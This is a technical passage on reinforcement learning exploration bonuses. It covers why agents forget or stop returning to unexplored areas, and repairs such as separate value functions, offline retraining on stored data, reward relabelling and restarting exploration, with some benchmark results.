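Detachment depends on forgetting as well as on fading. An agent like MBIE-EB, which solves for the value of every state each time it plans, would still value the left corridor, since a full bonus 100 steps away is worth 0.37 at the junction. A policy network that trains only on recent experience keeps no record of that value. Bonus depletion helped the agents of Henaff and colleagues by sending them on to a new corridor, but it also removes the bonuses that would lead an agent back to a corridor it left half explored.

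A decay schedule makes detachment permanent. The bonus at square 101 shrinks along with all the others, so an agent that returns there late in training has little reason to go further.

An agent can also forget what it learned if it trains on the bonus alone and receives the task reward only afterwards. Suppose the pretrained agent gets through each of ten rooms with a probability of 95%, and so reaches the end in 60% of episodes. The first updates on the task reward use mostly data from the early rooms, but they change weights that also control behaviour in the later ones. If the chance of getting through each room falls to 80%, the agent reaches the end in only 11% of episodes. It then has only about a fifth as much experience of the last room to relearn from.

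Behaviour that persists after the bonus is removed isn't always useful later. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes agents that face a series of tasks and keep an archive of varied policies to reuse. In one test, the agents trained with an episodic count bonus, which was removed for evaluation. Over 20 runs, the bonus did not consistently help them with later tasks. The paper suggests that a bonus can add competent behaviours to the archive but also shift the archive towards exploratory ones, which are harder to reuse.

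### Repairing the agent after the bonus

The simplest protection is to keep the bonus out of the task values, as PIES does and as Morere and Ramos do with their separate value function U. In the taxi task, Morere and Ramos lowered the weight on U as κ = 1/(1 + ct), where t is training time and c sets the speed. A very fast fade (c = 100,000) quickly led to returns fairly close to the maximum. A slower one (c = 0.1) performed worse at first but later found a better policy. The speed still matters, but it affects only which experience the agent collects.

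After an agent has trained on a mixture of task reward and bonus, its stored data may be more useful than its policy. In *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) let an agent with an RND bonus collect experience, then discard its network and train a new one on all the stored data using only the task reward. This takes more computation but no further steps in the environment.

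They illustrate the idea with a robot that must get past a wall to reach an apple. The robot starts with demonstrations of a long route over the wall, although a shorter one runs underneath. Without a bonus, the robot kept to the long route. With a strong count bonus, it explored so widely that its data included trips to the apple by the short route, but its own policy did worse than before because it could still earn bonuses in unexplored parts of the map. The new network, trained on the same data without the bonus, found the short route.

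The table summarizes results on simulated robots, with five runs per task. Scores are averages across tasks.

| Tasks | Compared with | Score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hand and kitchen tasks | IQL, no bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 |
| The same six, less training | Cal-QL, no bonus | 65.6 | 75.0 |
| Three tasks that need more exploration | IQL, no bonus | 44.3 | 114.0 |
| Two running tasks with rare rewards | RLPD with an RND bonus | 27.5 | 73.0 |

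IQL, Cal-QL and RLPD are standard algorithms that can learn from stored data. The last row is the closest to a test of persistence, because both agents had a bonus, and in some runs the new network succeeded even though the exploring agent never reached the goal. It is also the least certain row, since the scores on one of its two tasks were 18 and 48, with standard errors of about 16 each. Retraining didn't always help, and on one kitchen task it lowered Cal-QL's score from 85 to 72.

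Mark and colleagues also measured the RND bonus during training. It did not fall to zero on either of the two tasks they report, and on one, a large maze, it rose. An agent that relied on the bonus fading with experience would have kept exploring there, even though its buffer already held enough good data for a strong policy.

To test whether a new network was enough, the researchers also trained one from scratch on the same data but kept the old bonus in the reward. It did much worse than the network trained on the task reward alone, so in these tasks the old objective was a greater obstacle than the old network. They then trained the new network with TD3, a standard algorithm that doesn't keep its value estimates low for actions missing from the data. On both tasks they tried, the value estimates exploded and the policy failed.

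These comparisons omit the case where the old network keeps training on the task reward alone. An agent is in this situation after the bonus fades out, and testing this case would show how much of the gain needs a new network.

A task policy can learn from the data of an explorer that performs the task poorly. When Schäfer and colleagues trained an explorer on the bonus alone, it never earned high returns in DeepSea, but the task policy learned to solve the problem from the explorer's data.

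A milder repair is to relabel the buffer by recalculating the stored bonuses, as DEEP does. In the example with a million stored steps, this removes the entire 800,000-step delay, because the average bonus in the data drops to zero at once. The value estimates then need only about 160 more updates to loop B, as in the first calculation. Relabelling is possible only if the agent stores the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards separately or can recompute one of them, and it can't supply data about loop A that the agent never collected.

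Resetting the estimates can lead the agent to collect such data. If a designer sets the estimates for both loops to an optimistic value of 20 when the bonus ends, the agent has to try both to find out that they are worth less. The estimate for loop B falls below 10 after about 180 visits, and the agent leaves it for good, whether or not it had ever learned the value of loop A. Resetting a large network to random weights does not make its estimates optimistic in this way, so the agent also needs data that cover the alternative.

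The last option is to turn exploration back on. Morere and Ramos stopped exploration after 20 episodes of Cliff Walking and restarted it 10 episodes later. Both kinds of agent, including those with the bonus mixed into their values, then resumed improving at a similar rate. An entropy bonus also restarts exploration in a policy that has become almost deterministic. In the two-action example, an agent that chooses the better action once in a million times needs 6.25 million updates to recover without the entropy bonus, and about 450,000 with a temperature of 0.2. The temperature then has to come down to remove the bias it adds.
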